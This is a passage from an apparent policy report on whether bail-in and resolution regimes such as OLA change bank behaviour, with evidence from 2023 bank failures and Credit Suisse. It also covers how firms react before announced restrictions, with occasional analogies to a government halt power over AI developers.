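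In the model's main case, officials carry out a bail-in when a bank's capital falls to 3.6% of its assets. For example, a bank might have $1,000 billion of assets and $40 billion of capital, of which $10 billion belongs to shareholders and $30 billion is junior debt. If it loses $5 billion, its capital ratio drops to about 3.5% and the bail-in wipes out the shareholders' remaining $5 billion, so they lose $10 billion in total, plus any future profits. They can avoid the bail-in by putting in new money while the ratio is still above the trigger. Under the bailout regime, they would keep a smaller share of a bank that the government had just strengthened, so they have no reason to put in their own money first.

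Of the three regimes, bail-in is the only one in which owners rebuild capital on their own during distress. A bail-in that comes early, while the shares still have value, gives owners something to save. Owners lose everything in bankruptcy too, but when a bank is close to failure, new capital mostly makes its debts safer, so the owners pay for it and the lenders get much of the benefit.

The model's bank starts with capital of 9.6% of assets in the bailout regime, 12.3% in the bail-in regime, and even more in the bankruptcy regime. Under bail-in, lenders know that owners who fear a bail-in will add capital later, so they charge less interest, and the bank can safely begin with more debt than under bankruptcy. A higher capital ratio in good times therefore doesn't prove that one regime is better than another. Congress was considering the choice between regimes in 2017, when the House of Representatives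 passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a bill that would have replaced OLA with bankruptcy.

Acting much earlier helps little, since raising the trigger from 3.6% to 4.5% reduces expected default costs only slightly and makes the bank less valuable. The threat also works less well when disaster comes suddenly. If the yearly chance of a sudden crash in asset values rises from 2% to 4%, the best trigger falls from 3.9% to 1.6%, and the bank's starting capital falls from 14.3% to 10.5%. Extra capital gives owners less protection against a crash that can destroy the bank overnight, so they have less reason to pay for it. An AI developer would likewise have less reason to do extra testing if it thought that testing would seldom prevent the event that triggers a halt order.

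All these results assume that officials are committed to the regime they have announced and that everyone knows they are. The model shows how banks would respond to a threat they believed, but not whether they believe this one.

### Did the eight giants respond after all?

To test the model, Berger and colleagues compared the eight US global systemically important banks with the 42 next-largest listed bank holding companies. They used the seven years before the crisis, when the eight could expect a bailout, and the seven years from July 2010 to June 2017. They left out the crisis, which avoids some of the problems Ignatowski and Korte had with their starting period.

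The eight banks' capital ratios rose 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points more than those of the other 42, depending on the measure of capital. The model had predicted a rise of 2.7 points, the top of that range. The result was similar without Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which became bank holding companies only during the crisis.

Berger and colleagues also estimated how fast banks move toward the capital ratio they want. Suppose a bank is aiming for 10% but would end the quarter at 8% if it paid its usual dividend and kept the rest of its profits. It will end at 8.2% if it closes a tenth of that gap each quarter, or 8.4% if it closes a fifth. The eight giants more than doubled their speed after 2010, while the other banks slowed slightly.

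This result does not necessarily contradict Ignatowski and Korte's, because the two studies measure different things over different periods. A bank can hold more capital without making safer loans. Berger and colleagues' data also run five years longer, covering the years when regulators put most of the new regime into effect.

The larger difficulty is that regulators were ordering the same eight banks to hold more capital, through surcharges that did not apply to the other 42, so comparing the two groups cannot remove the surcharges' effect. Annual stress tests could also stop a weak bank from paying dividends. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and credit "some combination" of the bail-in regime, stress tests and other policies.

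The largest banks adjusted their capital at about the same speed whether they were above or below their target. If their owners had been hurrying to avoid a takeover, the banks should have adjusted fastest when they had too little capital. This result points toward the other policies, because it looks more like banks managing their capital closely to satisfy regulators than banks whose owners fear losing everything.

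Credit rating agencies provide better evidence that OLA itself mattered. They used to raise the ratings of giant banks because they expected government support. According to Berger and colleagues, that increase had largely disappeared for the eight banks after Dodd-Frank, and both Moody's and Fitch gave OLA as a reason. However, this shows what the agencies thought creditors should expect, not whether the banks changed their behavior.

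After 2010 large US banks pulled back from risky business such as loans to heavily indebted companies and trading in junk bonds. Using a model fitted to market prices, Falasconi attributes about half of the rise in the extra return that banks demanded for holding risky assets to lower bailout expectations, and about half to tighter regulation. That split depends on the model, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole change to either cause. Some of the risk also moved to lenders outside the banking system. Falasconi cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that when supervisors clamped down on loans to indebted companies, closely supervised banks made fewer of them and lenders outside the banking system made more.

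### Europe after the 2014 directive

European officials have used their resolution powers, so Europe offers evidence that the US does not. The European Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 requires a failing bank's owners and junior creditors to take losses before the bank can get outside support. Ignatowski and Korte expected little from the new system because many national and European authorities would share the decisions, and the planned rescue fund was €55 billion for a banking sector of more than €30 trillion.

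*Fluctuating bail-in expectations and effects on market discipline* (Giuliana, 2022) studied how EU banks' bonds responded to events from 2012 to 2017, including votes on the bail-in law and decisions about failing banks. The law exposes a bank's unsecured bonds to losses but protects its secured bonds. General bad news about a bank is therefore unlikely to explain a wider gap between the yields on its two types of bonds on the day of an announcement. The gap widened when officials showed they were serious about imposing losses on creditors and narrowed when they treated creditors leniently.

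Giuliana then compared the banks whose bondholders had reacted most with the others over the next six months. The banks with the largest rise in expected losses retained more of their profits and shifted somewhat toward safer assets. Over the whole series of events, their ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets rose by 1.7 percentage points, about a third of the Basel III requirement. Giuliana excluded the banks that had failed, so these banks were learning from what happened to others.

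This design links banks' conduct to a change in what lenders believed, which neither American study does. OLA might have had less effect because US officials have not used it to refuse a bailout. Giuliana cites a theory by Shapiro and Skeie in which a government earns a reputation for refusing bailouts only by refusing some, even though refusing does harm. Passing a law can still have an effect by itself, since one of the largest reactions in Giuliana's data came when EU finance ministers approved the directive.

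Who holds the power also seems to matter. Under the euro area's Single Resolution Mechanism, a central board backed by a common fund took over decisions about large banks. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* uses credit ratings to identify banks that would have benefited from a bailout, and finds that those under the central board cut their risks more than other banks did. The directive alone had no such effect. The difference may have arisen because banks outside the euro area had less of a problem to correct, or because a distant board finds it easier than a national government to let a local bank's creditors lose money. The reduction was larger at banks with valuable franchises, as one would expect if owners take less risk when they have more to lose.

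The European evidence is less discouraging about big banks than the American evidence, though it is not consistent. Giuliana found that lenders' sensitivity to risk increased most at the banks that had the largest implicit guarantees. Cutura compared bonds from the same bank that matured before and after January 2016, when the power to impose losses took effect, and found that investors demanded about 10 to 15 basis points more on the later bonds. The increase was smaller for global systemically important banks, but that difference could have been due to chance. Giuliana also cites Behn and Schramm, who found that banks made safer corporate loans after regulators listed them as global systemically important banks.

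Silva and Horváth (2026), in *Expected Bail-in Costs, Bank Risk-taking and Real Effects*, used an international sample and a more direct measure of the losses creditors expect. Some credit default swaps pay out when officials impose losses on a bank's creditors, while otherwise identical swaps do not. The swaps with this coverage cost 17% more on average. Banks with higher expected losses for creditors took less risk, but they also charged their business customers more for loans, and those firms invested less and grew more slowly.

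## What authorities did when large banks failed in 2023

Lenders and bank owners learn the most about how officials will treat a failing large bank by watching what they do when one fails. Four large banks failed within two months in the spring of 2023: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in the US, and Credit Suisse in Switzerland. None of these failures directly tested OLA, because the three American banks were insured banks, which the FDIC closes under an older law, and Credit Suisse came under Swiss law. But they do show how officials choose between imposing losses and risking a panic.

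### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and served mainly venture capital investors and the companies they fund. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how fast it collapsed. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was looking for new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were due to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of Friday, March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

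The FDIC first followed the ordinary rule of choosing the method that costs its insurance fund least. It moved the insured deposits to a new institution and told customers with more than the insured amount that they would get part of the excess within a week and a certificate for the rest. Those customers might eventually have recovered most of their money, but officials were prepared to let them take a loss.

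By Sunday, Signature Bank in New York, with $110 billion in assets, was facing a run too. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC voted unanimously to recommend the systemic risk exception, according to letters to the Treasury from the Federal Reserve (2023) and Gruenberg (2023). Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen agreed. In a joint statement, the three agencies promised that all depositors would be paid in full and that taxpayers would bear none of the losses (reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023). The exception is part of a 1991 law (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Failures*, 2023), which Congress had passed to make bailouts less likely.

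After two days, officials abandoned a plan to impose losses on large depositors, much as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The Financial Stability Board attributes the decision more to the two banks' similarity to other banks, whose uninsured depositors might also have fled, than to their size. On the same Sunday, the Federal Reserve offered to lend to any eligible bank for up to a year against the face value of its safe securities, even if their market price had fallen. Farhi and Tirole warned about this kind of general support because it helps every bank that has made the same bad bet.

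The banks' shareholders lost their investments, and the FDIC removed the boards and most senior executives. Its staff expected bondholders and other general creditors to recover nothing. In 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors would cost $15.8 billion, $14.2 billion of it for Silicon Valley Bank. The law required the FDIC to recover that money from other banks through a special charge.

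The Bank of England dealt with Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary over the same weekend. On Friday it announced that the subsidiary would enter insolvency, but on Monday it used its resolution powers to sell the business to HSBC for £1. The previous owner lost its whole investment, including the subsidiary's loss-absorbing debt. The resolution was quick and successful, but it was also easy, because the subsidiary had only about £11.6 billion in assets and the loss fell on an American parent that had already failed.

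### The sale of First Republic

First Republic, a bank with about $230 billion in assets and mostly wealthy customers, came under pressure at the same time. About 68% of its deposits were uninsured. Officials hoped for a private solution. In their *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC*, Yellen, Powell and colleagues (2023) welcomed the $30 billion that eleven banks deposited in First Republic on March 16.

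When First Republic failed on May 1, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase, already the largest US bank, which paid $10.6 billion and took over all the deposits and nearly all the assets. The FDIC agreed to share losses on some of the loans and estimated that the failure would cost its deposit insurance fund $13 billion. Officials did not use the systemic risk exception this time, but uninsured depositors still lost nothing because JPMorgan took on their accounts. Shareholders and unsecured creditors were not bailed out.

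Officials were poorly prepared for all three failures. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and Signature had not yet filed one. None of the three had to issue the long-term debt that the largest banks must issue to absorb losses. If they had, bondholders would have taken some of the losses before depositors, and officials would have had less to fear from refusing to rescue the depositors.

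US officials refused to let depositors lose money in the failures of 2023, but a single-point-of-entry resolution under OLA would not require depositors to take losses. Those failures therefore do not show whether officials would be willing to impose losses on the bondholders of a giant bank's parent company.

### Credit Suisse and the plan that officials did not use

Credit Suisse was a global systemically important bank, and its failure was much closer to what OLA was designed for. After years of scandals and losses, its customers withdrew as much as 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF), or roughly $15 billion, a day in early October 2022. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun preparing for its possible failure that summer. The bank had seemed ready for resolution, having earned full marks for its planning only months before the rescue (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn,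 Swiss watchdog says*, 2023).

Customers fled Credit Suisse again in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. By Sunday, March 19, the orders for a forced restructuring were "ready for signature", according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). Foreign regulators had seen the documents and were ready to cooperate. The Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to take over Credit Suisse.

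| | Merger with UBS | Restructuring that FINMA had prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (about CHF 16 billion) | Lost everything | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds (over CHF 50 billion) | Kept their claims | Would have received shares in exchange |
| Swiss government | Guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of losses, after the first CHF 5 billion, and up to CHF 100 billion of central bank loans | Would have guaranteed a CHF 100 billion central bank loan |
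| Credit Suisse | Became part of UBS | Would have reopened with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets |

Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds were additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which a bank can write off under conditions set out in their terms. Government support was one of those conditions, so FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write them off. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders kept CHF 3 billion while the AT1 holders got nothing. Several foreign authorities, including the Bank of England, made statements to reassure investors in AT1 bonds elsewhere. The Swiss government also used an emergency decree to stop the shareholders of both banks from voting on the merger.

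The public support cost little in the end. Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May 2023, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

### Why the Swiss chose a merger

FINMA gives several reasons for preferring the merger. A restructuring would have turned debt into capital but would not have brought in any cash. Credit Suisse was running out of cash, so the government would have had to support it either way. Customers might have kept leaving a restructured Credit Suisse but were likely to trust UBS at once. No country had restructured a giant bank this way, and markets were already nervous.

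The merger also left the authorities with a second chance. If it had failed, they could still have turned the bonds into capital. If a restructuring had failed, only bankruptcy would have remained. Suppose that each measure had an 80% chance of working. Starting with the restructuring would then carry a 20% risk of bankruptcy, while starting with the merger and keeping the restructuring in reserve would carry a risk of only 4%. (This assumes that a failed merger would not have made the restructuring any harder.)

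US securities law added to the uncertainty. Americans held a large share of Credit Suisse's bonds. Under US law, exchanging bonds for shares counts as a sale of securities, which the bank must register unless it qualifies for an exemption. FINMA had found an approach that it expected to comply with the law, but staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission told the Financial Stability Board that there would have been legal challenges.

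Swiss finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that winding up a global bank was legally possible, but that in practice "the economic damage would be considerable" (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

A Swiss government-appointed panel, the Expert Group on Banking Stability, interviewed foreign officials and private institutions, most of whom considered a global financial crisis much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. The Financial Stability Board found no major obstacle to the restructuring and concluded that the international rules for resolving banks were sound. But the Board wrote those rules and the Swiss officials were defending their own decision, so neither side was impartial, and nobody can now test which was right.

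FINMA resolves a bank only if nothing else would stabilize it equally well. OLA similarly requires the Treasury Secretary to find that no private buyer or investor can prevent the default. Lenders can therefore expect officials to look for a buyer first, and a buyer will usually honor the failing bank's debts. Switzerland no longer has a bank large enough to buy UBS, so its officials could not easily repeat what they did in 2023. They are not fully prepared to resolve UBS either. Bloomberg's *UBS Making Progress on Wind-Down Plans, Swiss Watchdog Says* reports that FINMA considers UBS's restructuring plans workable, but not its emergency plan for keeping essential Swiss services running.

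### What investors and depositors expected

Prices just before the merger suggest that investors in Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds took the threat of losses seriously. On Friday, March 17, AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16 billion were worth only about CHF 5 billion, or 31% of face value. If investors expected either full repayment or nothing, this price implies that they saw about a 69% chance of losing everything. (The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because buyers also want compensation for taking such a gamble.)

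Other bondholders seem to have expected losses too. In July 2023, representatives of 13 large global investors told the Financial Stability Board that the market had mostly expected the authorities to put Credit Suisse into resolution, with shareholders and then bondholders taking losses in the order set by law. This is a small group recalling its views four months later. But if they were right, investors had believed in the Swiss resolution regime, and officials then treated most bondholders better than they had expected. Lenders to other giant banks would have reason to think a rescue was more likely next time. Giuliana found a similar reaction in earlier European cases.

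The main estimates of US bailout expectations provide little evidence about how the events of 2023 affected those expectations. Berndt and colleagues' data end in 2022, and Falasconi found that confidence in rescues began growing about ten years before the bank failures.

First Republic failed seven weeks after officials protected every depositor at two similar banks, so its customers evidently did not treat that rescue as a promise to everyone. Their doubt may have been slight, however, because moving money costs a depositor almost nothing and even a little doubt is enough to start a run.

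Officials had protected uninsured depositors at two banks without promising to do the same elsewhere, and the Financial Stability Board noted that customers of smaller banks might be treated differently. This uncertainty favors the biggest banks, because a company with millions of dollars in its account has a reason to move to a bank it is sure the government would save. First Republic's customers became customers of such a bank when JPMorgan bought First Republic. The Financial Stability Board warned that continuing to sell failed banks to large ones could make the too-big-to-fail problem worse.

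### Did the threat survive?

Skeptics see the Credit Suisse case as close to proof that officials will not use a resolution power on a giant bank. Credit Suisse had plenty of loss-absorbing debt, its regulator had spent months preparing, and foreign authorities were willing to help. If officials would not use the power under those conditions, lenders may reasonably doubt that they ever will.

Defenders of the system reply that the plan was useful even though nobody carried it out. According to Swissinfo, FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said that the restructuring and emergency plans had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier. FINMA says it would have imposed the restructuring that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. That prospect may have helped bring about the merger, since Credit Suisse's shareholders would have received nothing in a restructuring.

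Both arguments have some force, but they apply to different people. The owners of the American banks lost everything, most of their top managers lost their jobs, and Credit Suisse's shareholders kept only a little, so owners and managers of other banks still have good reason to fear failure. But uninsured depositors and most of Credit Suisse's bondholders lost nothing. The events of 2023 therefore weakened the threat to lenders, who are supposed to charge risky banks higher rates, far more than the threat to owners and managers.

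Fear of losing everything had not made Credit Suisse careful. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews there and recorded 382 problems for the bank to fix, rating 113 of them high-risk or critical. Bonuses stayed high even in years of large losses. FINMA could restrict the bank's business or demand more capital, but it could not impose fines, a power it now wants. A government that relied on a halt power over AI might similarly need milder penalties for the years before an emergency.

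A bank that became safer because its owners feared resolution would be less likely to fail, and so less likely to appear among the 2023 cases. One bank's recklessness therefore doesn't prove that the threat of resolution is ineffective in general.

### How ready US officials are to use OLA

The FDIC has made formal progress in preparing to use OLA but has lost many of the staff who would do the work. In 2023, its inspector general found that the agency had not kept a consistent focus on OLA in more than twelve years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog finds problems with FDIC large bank alternative liquidation program* (2023). The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and the FDIC still had to complete four of them as of February 2026, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*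 (2026). The same report repeats an earlier warning that the FDIC had not fully defined what individual staff members would do in an OLA resolution.

The FDIC's workforce shrank by a fifth in 2025, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000. The division responsible for giant banks also lost more than a fifth of its staff, with significant staff losses in its Resolution Readiness Branch. Regulators can rehire people, but a bank may fail before new staff have learned the job.

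The FDIC's leaders have focused on failures like those of 2023. In the speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill 2025), Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, set out his priorities. He wants to sell a failed bank over a weekend instead of running it through a temporary bridge bank. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature continued to lose deposits and value after the FDIC took them over. The FDIC also took on $273 billion of loans from the Federal Reserve after the three failures, at a penalty rate that alone cost about $1 billion. Hill did not mention OLA in the speech.

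A weekend sale is a sensible goal for a regional bank but much less realistic for a bank with trillions of dollars in assets, because few if any buyers would be large enough. Without a buyer, officials would have to choose between OLA, bankruptcy and a rescue. Hill discussed the securities-law problem that arose in the Credit Suisse case, and the FDIC now chairs an international task force on it. The problem mainly affects countries that keep the failed company in existence and convert its bonds directly into shares. OLA instead moves the business to a new company.

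Regulators are also reconsidering what banks must do to prepare for failure. In May 2026, after reviewing the latest living wills of the eight biggest US banks, Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC expected to discuss changes to the living-will process with the Federal Reserve. The changes would drop or modify requirements whose benefits did not justify the burden. The next month the FDIC proposed to cut the separate plans that large insured banks file. According to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026), Hill also wanted to lower insurance charges for larger banks that prove they could quickly give the FDIC or a buyer the information needed in a failure.

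Practical tests of this kind may prepare the FDIC better than long written plans do. But investors may find the tests harder to see, and Cetorelli and Traina's results suggest that lenders responded to published living wills. If so, lighter planning requirements could make a rescue seem more likely again, even if Congress leaves OLA unchanged.

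## How firms in other industries behave before an announced restriction

The bank studies can't show whether firms rush to act before a restriction takes effect. Ignatowski and Korte, for example, left out the year in which Dodd-Frank was still a bill. Other industries offer better evidence, because researchers could follow what people did between hearing of a restriction and becoming subject to it. Some people more than doubled the activity that was about to be restricted, while others changed little or cut back before they had to.

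### Rushing to beat a ban

On January 1, 2015, the Pacific island nation of Kiribati banned commercial fishing in the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California. Fishing there fell almost to zero afterward. Boat owners had known for some time before the ban that it might be coming. The earliest online mention of a full closure dates from September 2013, sixteen months before it took effect.

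McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite tracking to measure how many hours boats spent fishing in the future reserve each day. They compared it with the waters around Kiribati's two other island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometers away, where boats catch mostly the same kinds of tuna under the same government. Until August 2013, boats fished nearly the same amount in both areas. Then fishing increased in the future reserve and stayed level in the comparison waters.

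By this comparison, the prospect of closure increased fishing in the future reserve by 130%. The extra fishing equaled the amount that the ban prevented in its first year and a half. A simple comparison of 2014 with 2015 would overestimate the ban's benefit, because the rush inflated the 2014 figure.

Where anyone may fish, boats should already be fishing until no profit is left, so it is unclear how they could profitably fish more before a closure. McDermott and colleagues suggest that some fleets had something close to ownership of the area, because Kiribati limited access for some types of boat and because experienced crews knew the waters better than their rivals. Fleets increased their fishing roughly in proportion to how much they had fished there before, so the established fleets, which had the most to lose from the closure, did most of the extra fishing.

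The full effect may be larger than 130%. Kiribati had already restricted fishing in part of the area in 2008, before the satellite data begin, and the announcement of that restriction may have started an earlier rush. A brief burst of overfishing can also do lasting harm if it leaves too few fish for the population to recover.

McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening the time between planning a reserve and enforcing it. But McDermott acknowledges in the University of Oregon's *Plans for marine reserves can spark overfishing, study finds* that this is difficult because governments need time to win the support of the people affected.

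Chinese technology companies seem to have reacted similarly to US limits on the chips used to train AI. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips made by Nvidia, the leading supplier. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the A800, that complied with the rules. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. About $1 billion of the chips were due that year and the rest in 2024.

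The US extended its controls to the A800 that October. It planned to give sellers 30 days, but within a week it told Nvidia that the new rule applied immediately. The buyers kept the chips they had already received, but Nvidia needed a license to deliver any more. This case has no comparison group, and demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere in 2023, so nobody can say how much of the order was stockpiling.

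A rush can also begin before anyone knows whether a law will pass. McDermott and colleagues point out that US gun sales surged after the 2012 school shooting at Sandy Hook, when politicians called for tougher gun laws, which Congress did not pass.

### Cutting trees before the birds arrive

Kiribati's ban was sure to apply to every boat once it took effect. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 works more like a standby power, because it restricts how landowners use their land only if a protected animal lives there.

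The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in pine trees that are usually more than 70 years old. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a private landowner had to preserve between 60 and 300 acres of pine for each colony. Preserving 200 acres could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales. An owner whose land had no woodpeckers could cut every tree, even if the forest was ideal for them. The National Association of Home Builders advised developers that the safest course was to keep land uninhabitable for protected species, which it called the "scorched earth" technique.

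Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, describe the owner's choice with a simple model. An owner will cut early if

chance that birds arrive × chance that officials find them × income lost to the limits > cost of cutting early

Suppose an owner sees a 20% chance that woodpeckers will arrive and a 50% chance that officials will find them if they do, and would lose $100,000 if they were found. The expected loss is $10,000, so the owner will cut now if harvesting younger trees costs less than that. For owners interested only in timber, cutting early often cost less, because the most profitable age for cutting these pines was about 30 to 35 years. The owners who changed their plans were mostly those who had been keeping older trees for hunting or scenery.

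To test the model, Lueck and Michael examined 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990 and counted the woodpecker colonies near each one. Owners with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during the period. With 171 colonies, the average in the counties with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9%. The effect was also statistically significant for colonies within ten miles but not within five, possibly because some of the closest owners were already forbidden to cut.

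Most owners did nothing different. The average age at which owners cut their trees was about three years lower in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes, since the average would fall by that much if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

Even so, the early cutting destroyed enough forest for an estimated 25 to 76 colonies. In the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, it destroyed enough for 21 to 67 colonies, compared with the 84 that lived on private land there in the early 1980s. Lueck and Michael could not tell whether the law helped or harmed the species overall, because nobody knows how much of the protected forest its owners would otherwise have cut.

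Other landowners have also acted ahead of expected restrictions. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that owners developed their land about a year earlier because they expected limits. Land lost value when officials published a map showing it as habitat. Lueck and Michael also recount that in 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months.

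The early cutting near woodpeckers does not seem to have lasted. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it in the 1990s. Federal officials roughly halved the required acreage in a 1992 draft and introduced "safe harbor" agreements in 1995. According to News From The States, an owner who signs one must maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land. If more arrive, the owner may cut the trees they use after giving 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to move the birds. Owners who keep old trees therefore no longer risk extra restrictions. The agreements probably helped, though the most worried owners may also have finished cutting by then.

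Safe harbor agreements appeal to owners only because the government restricts habitat destruction. An expert quoted by News From The States warned that if the government stops treating habitat destruction as harm to a species, owners will be able to cut the trees without an agreement.

### Power plants that did not rush

In November 1990, a new US law created the Acid Rain Program, a national cap on sulfur dioxide from coal-burning power plants. The cap took effect in January 1995, starting with 263 older and dirtier generating units. Mine owners had four years' warning that their coal, especially high-sulfur coal, would become harder to sell.

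The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that owners of fossil fuels respond to such news by selling more right away, which lowers prices and increases pollution before the law takes effect. The fishing study was named after this effect, called the "green paradox". *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the idea on monthly coal deliveries to US power plants from 1986 to 1994. If Sinn was right, coal should have become cheaper, and the plants facing the new cap should have bought more of it and chosen dirtier kinds.

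Spot prices for coal (prices for immediate purchase) were 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulfur coal grew by about 40%. But the price fell for all plants at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Prices were lowest in 1990, and Bush did not sign the law until late that year, although his administration had proposed it in the summer of 1989. Something other than the law may have caused part of the drop.

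Compared with other plants in the same states, plants facing the cap in 1995 did not buy more coal before it took effect. They also switched to cleaner coal, starting with their spot purchases in 1991, and by 1993 the change was visible in all their purchases. Plants in states where regulators had to approve their compliance plans made larger cuts in the sulfur content of the coal they bought on the spot market. This is another sign that having to show a plan in advance can change firms' behavior early, as living wills may have done at banks.

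Di Maria and colleagues think the other plants had little opportunity to rush. Most coal came under contracts that lasted about ten years on average. Many plants already ran close to full capacity, and expanding an old plant made no sense for an advantage that would last only four years. In support of this explanation, plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 15% relative to other plants facing the cap.

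### Holding back to prevent a law

Firms may also behave better before a law passes because they hope to make it unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain that organizing and campaigning for a law is expensive, so an industry can deter people from doing so by voluntarily giving them part of what they want.

For example, a pollution law might be worth $50 million to the people who live near a group of factories, while campaigning for it would cost them $20 million, so they will campaign. But if the factories clean up enough to give their neighbors $31 million of that benefit, the law would add only $19 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The factories save money if this partial cleanup costs them less than the law would.

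A threat therefore has to be serious but avoidable to have this effect. Factories can safely ignore the neighbors if a campaign would cost the neighbors $60 million, and cleaning up early will not prevent a law that is certain to pass. Maxwell and colleagues use membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. As evidence for the theory, they report that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when membership increased.

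US drug companies faced a threat of this kind in 1993, when President Bill Clinton's health care task force was considering controls on drug prices. By one measure, drug company shares lost more than 40% of their value relative to the market in the year officials were preparing the plan. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) examines how the companies set prices during this period.

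No company could remove the threat alone. More than 20 companies made up three quarters of the market, and each would have preferred the others to keep their prices down. Merck promised in 1990 not to raise its prices faster than inflation, and no other major company followed. By March 1993, nine companies, including Merck, had made such promises. The industry's trade group then asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce a common limit, with independent audits. The department refused on October 1.

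The companies appear to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram looked at list prices for 106 of the best-selling drugs. In the six months ending in October 1993, companies changed 162 of these prices, counting each strength and package size separately, and 82 of the changes were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. Nothing comparable happened in any other six-month period from 1989 to 1996. Companies that sold more of their drugs to elderly patients were more likely to choose 4.2%, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. These companies had more to fear from regulation because the government could have controlled their prices through Medicare, its health insurance program for the elderly.

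The restraint was partly for show. Consumer prices had been rising by less than 4% a year, and the 4.2% seems to have come from the 1992 increase in drug makers' own prices. Most buyers also pay less than the list price, and Ellison and Wolfram found much weaker signs of coordination in the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics. But broad indexes of drug prices also rose more slowly in these years, so the slowdown was not limited to list prices. *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, an earlier paper by Ellison and Wolfram, found that companies with longer-lasting patents and growing political contributions slowed their price increases more than competitors did in 1992 and 1994.

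Congress dropped the reform in September 1994. It failed for several reasons, so nobody can say whether the companies' restraint helped to defeat it. The most affected companies did not make up for that restraint by raising prices faster afterward.

Firms in other industries have reacted similarly. Ellison and Wolfram cite Stango's finding that the larger credit card companies were more likely to cut their interest rates after politicians threatened to cap them. They also cite Erfle and McMillan's finding that, during the oil price shocks of the late 1970s, large US oil companies charged less for home heating oil, relative to the oil they sold to power companies, when television news covered the crisis heavily.

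### Why some rushed and others did not

Four conditions seem to matter most:

| Case | Was early action exempt? | Time available | Could people act early? | Could good conduct prevent the restriction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing in the Phoenix Islands | Yes | 16 months | Easily | No | Large rush |
| Cutting trees near woodpeckers | Yes | Until birds arrived | Easily | No | Small rush |
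| AI chips for China | Yes | Unknown to buyers | Yes, if Nvidia could deliver | No | Probable rush |
| Coal before the Acid Rain Program | Yes | 4 years | Mostly not | No | Little change in quantity, cleaner coal |
| Drug prices in 1993 | Probably | About 20 months | Easily | Possibly | Restraint |

Firms have little reason to rush to do something that a coming rule will undo or punish. If Kiribati had said in 2013 that it would deduct each boat's catch in the future reserve from its allowed catch elsewhere after 2015, captains would have gained little by rushing to fish there. But early action was exempt in most or all of these cases, so an exemption may be necessary but not sufficient for a rush.

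A gap between announcing a restriction and enforcing it is dangerous if it is long enough for people to do what the restriction will forbid. This can reconcile the fishing and coal studies, which seem to disagree about timing. McDermott and colleagues want a shorter gap because sixteen months allowed so much fishing, while Di Maria and colleagues suggest that four years may have been too short for power plants to react. A captain can change course in a day, but a power company needs years to build new capacity and many more to earn back the cost.

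The best evidence that flexibility matters comes from the coal study, where plants with fewer long-term contracts bought more coal than other plants facing the same law and deadline. Comparing fishing with coal is less convincing because the two industries differ in many other ways. However, the plants that chose to rely on spot purchases may also have differed from the others in ways besides their contracts.

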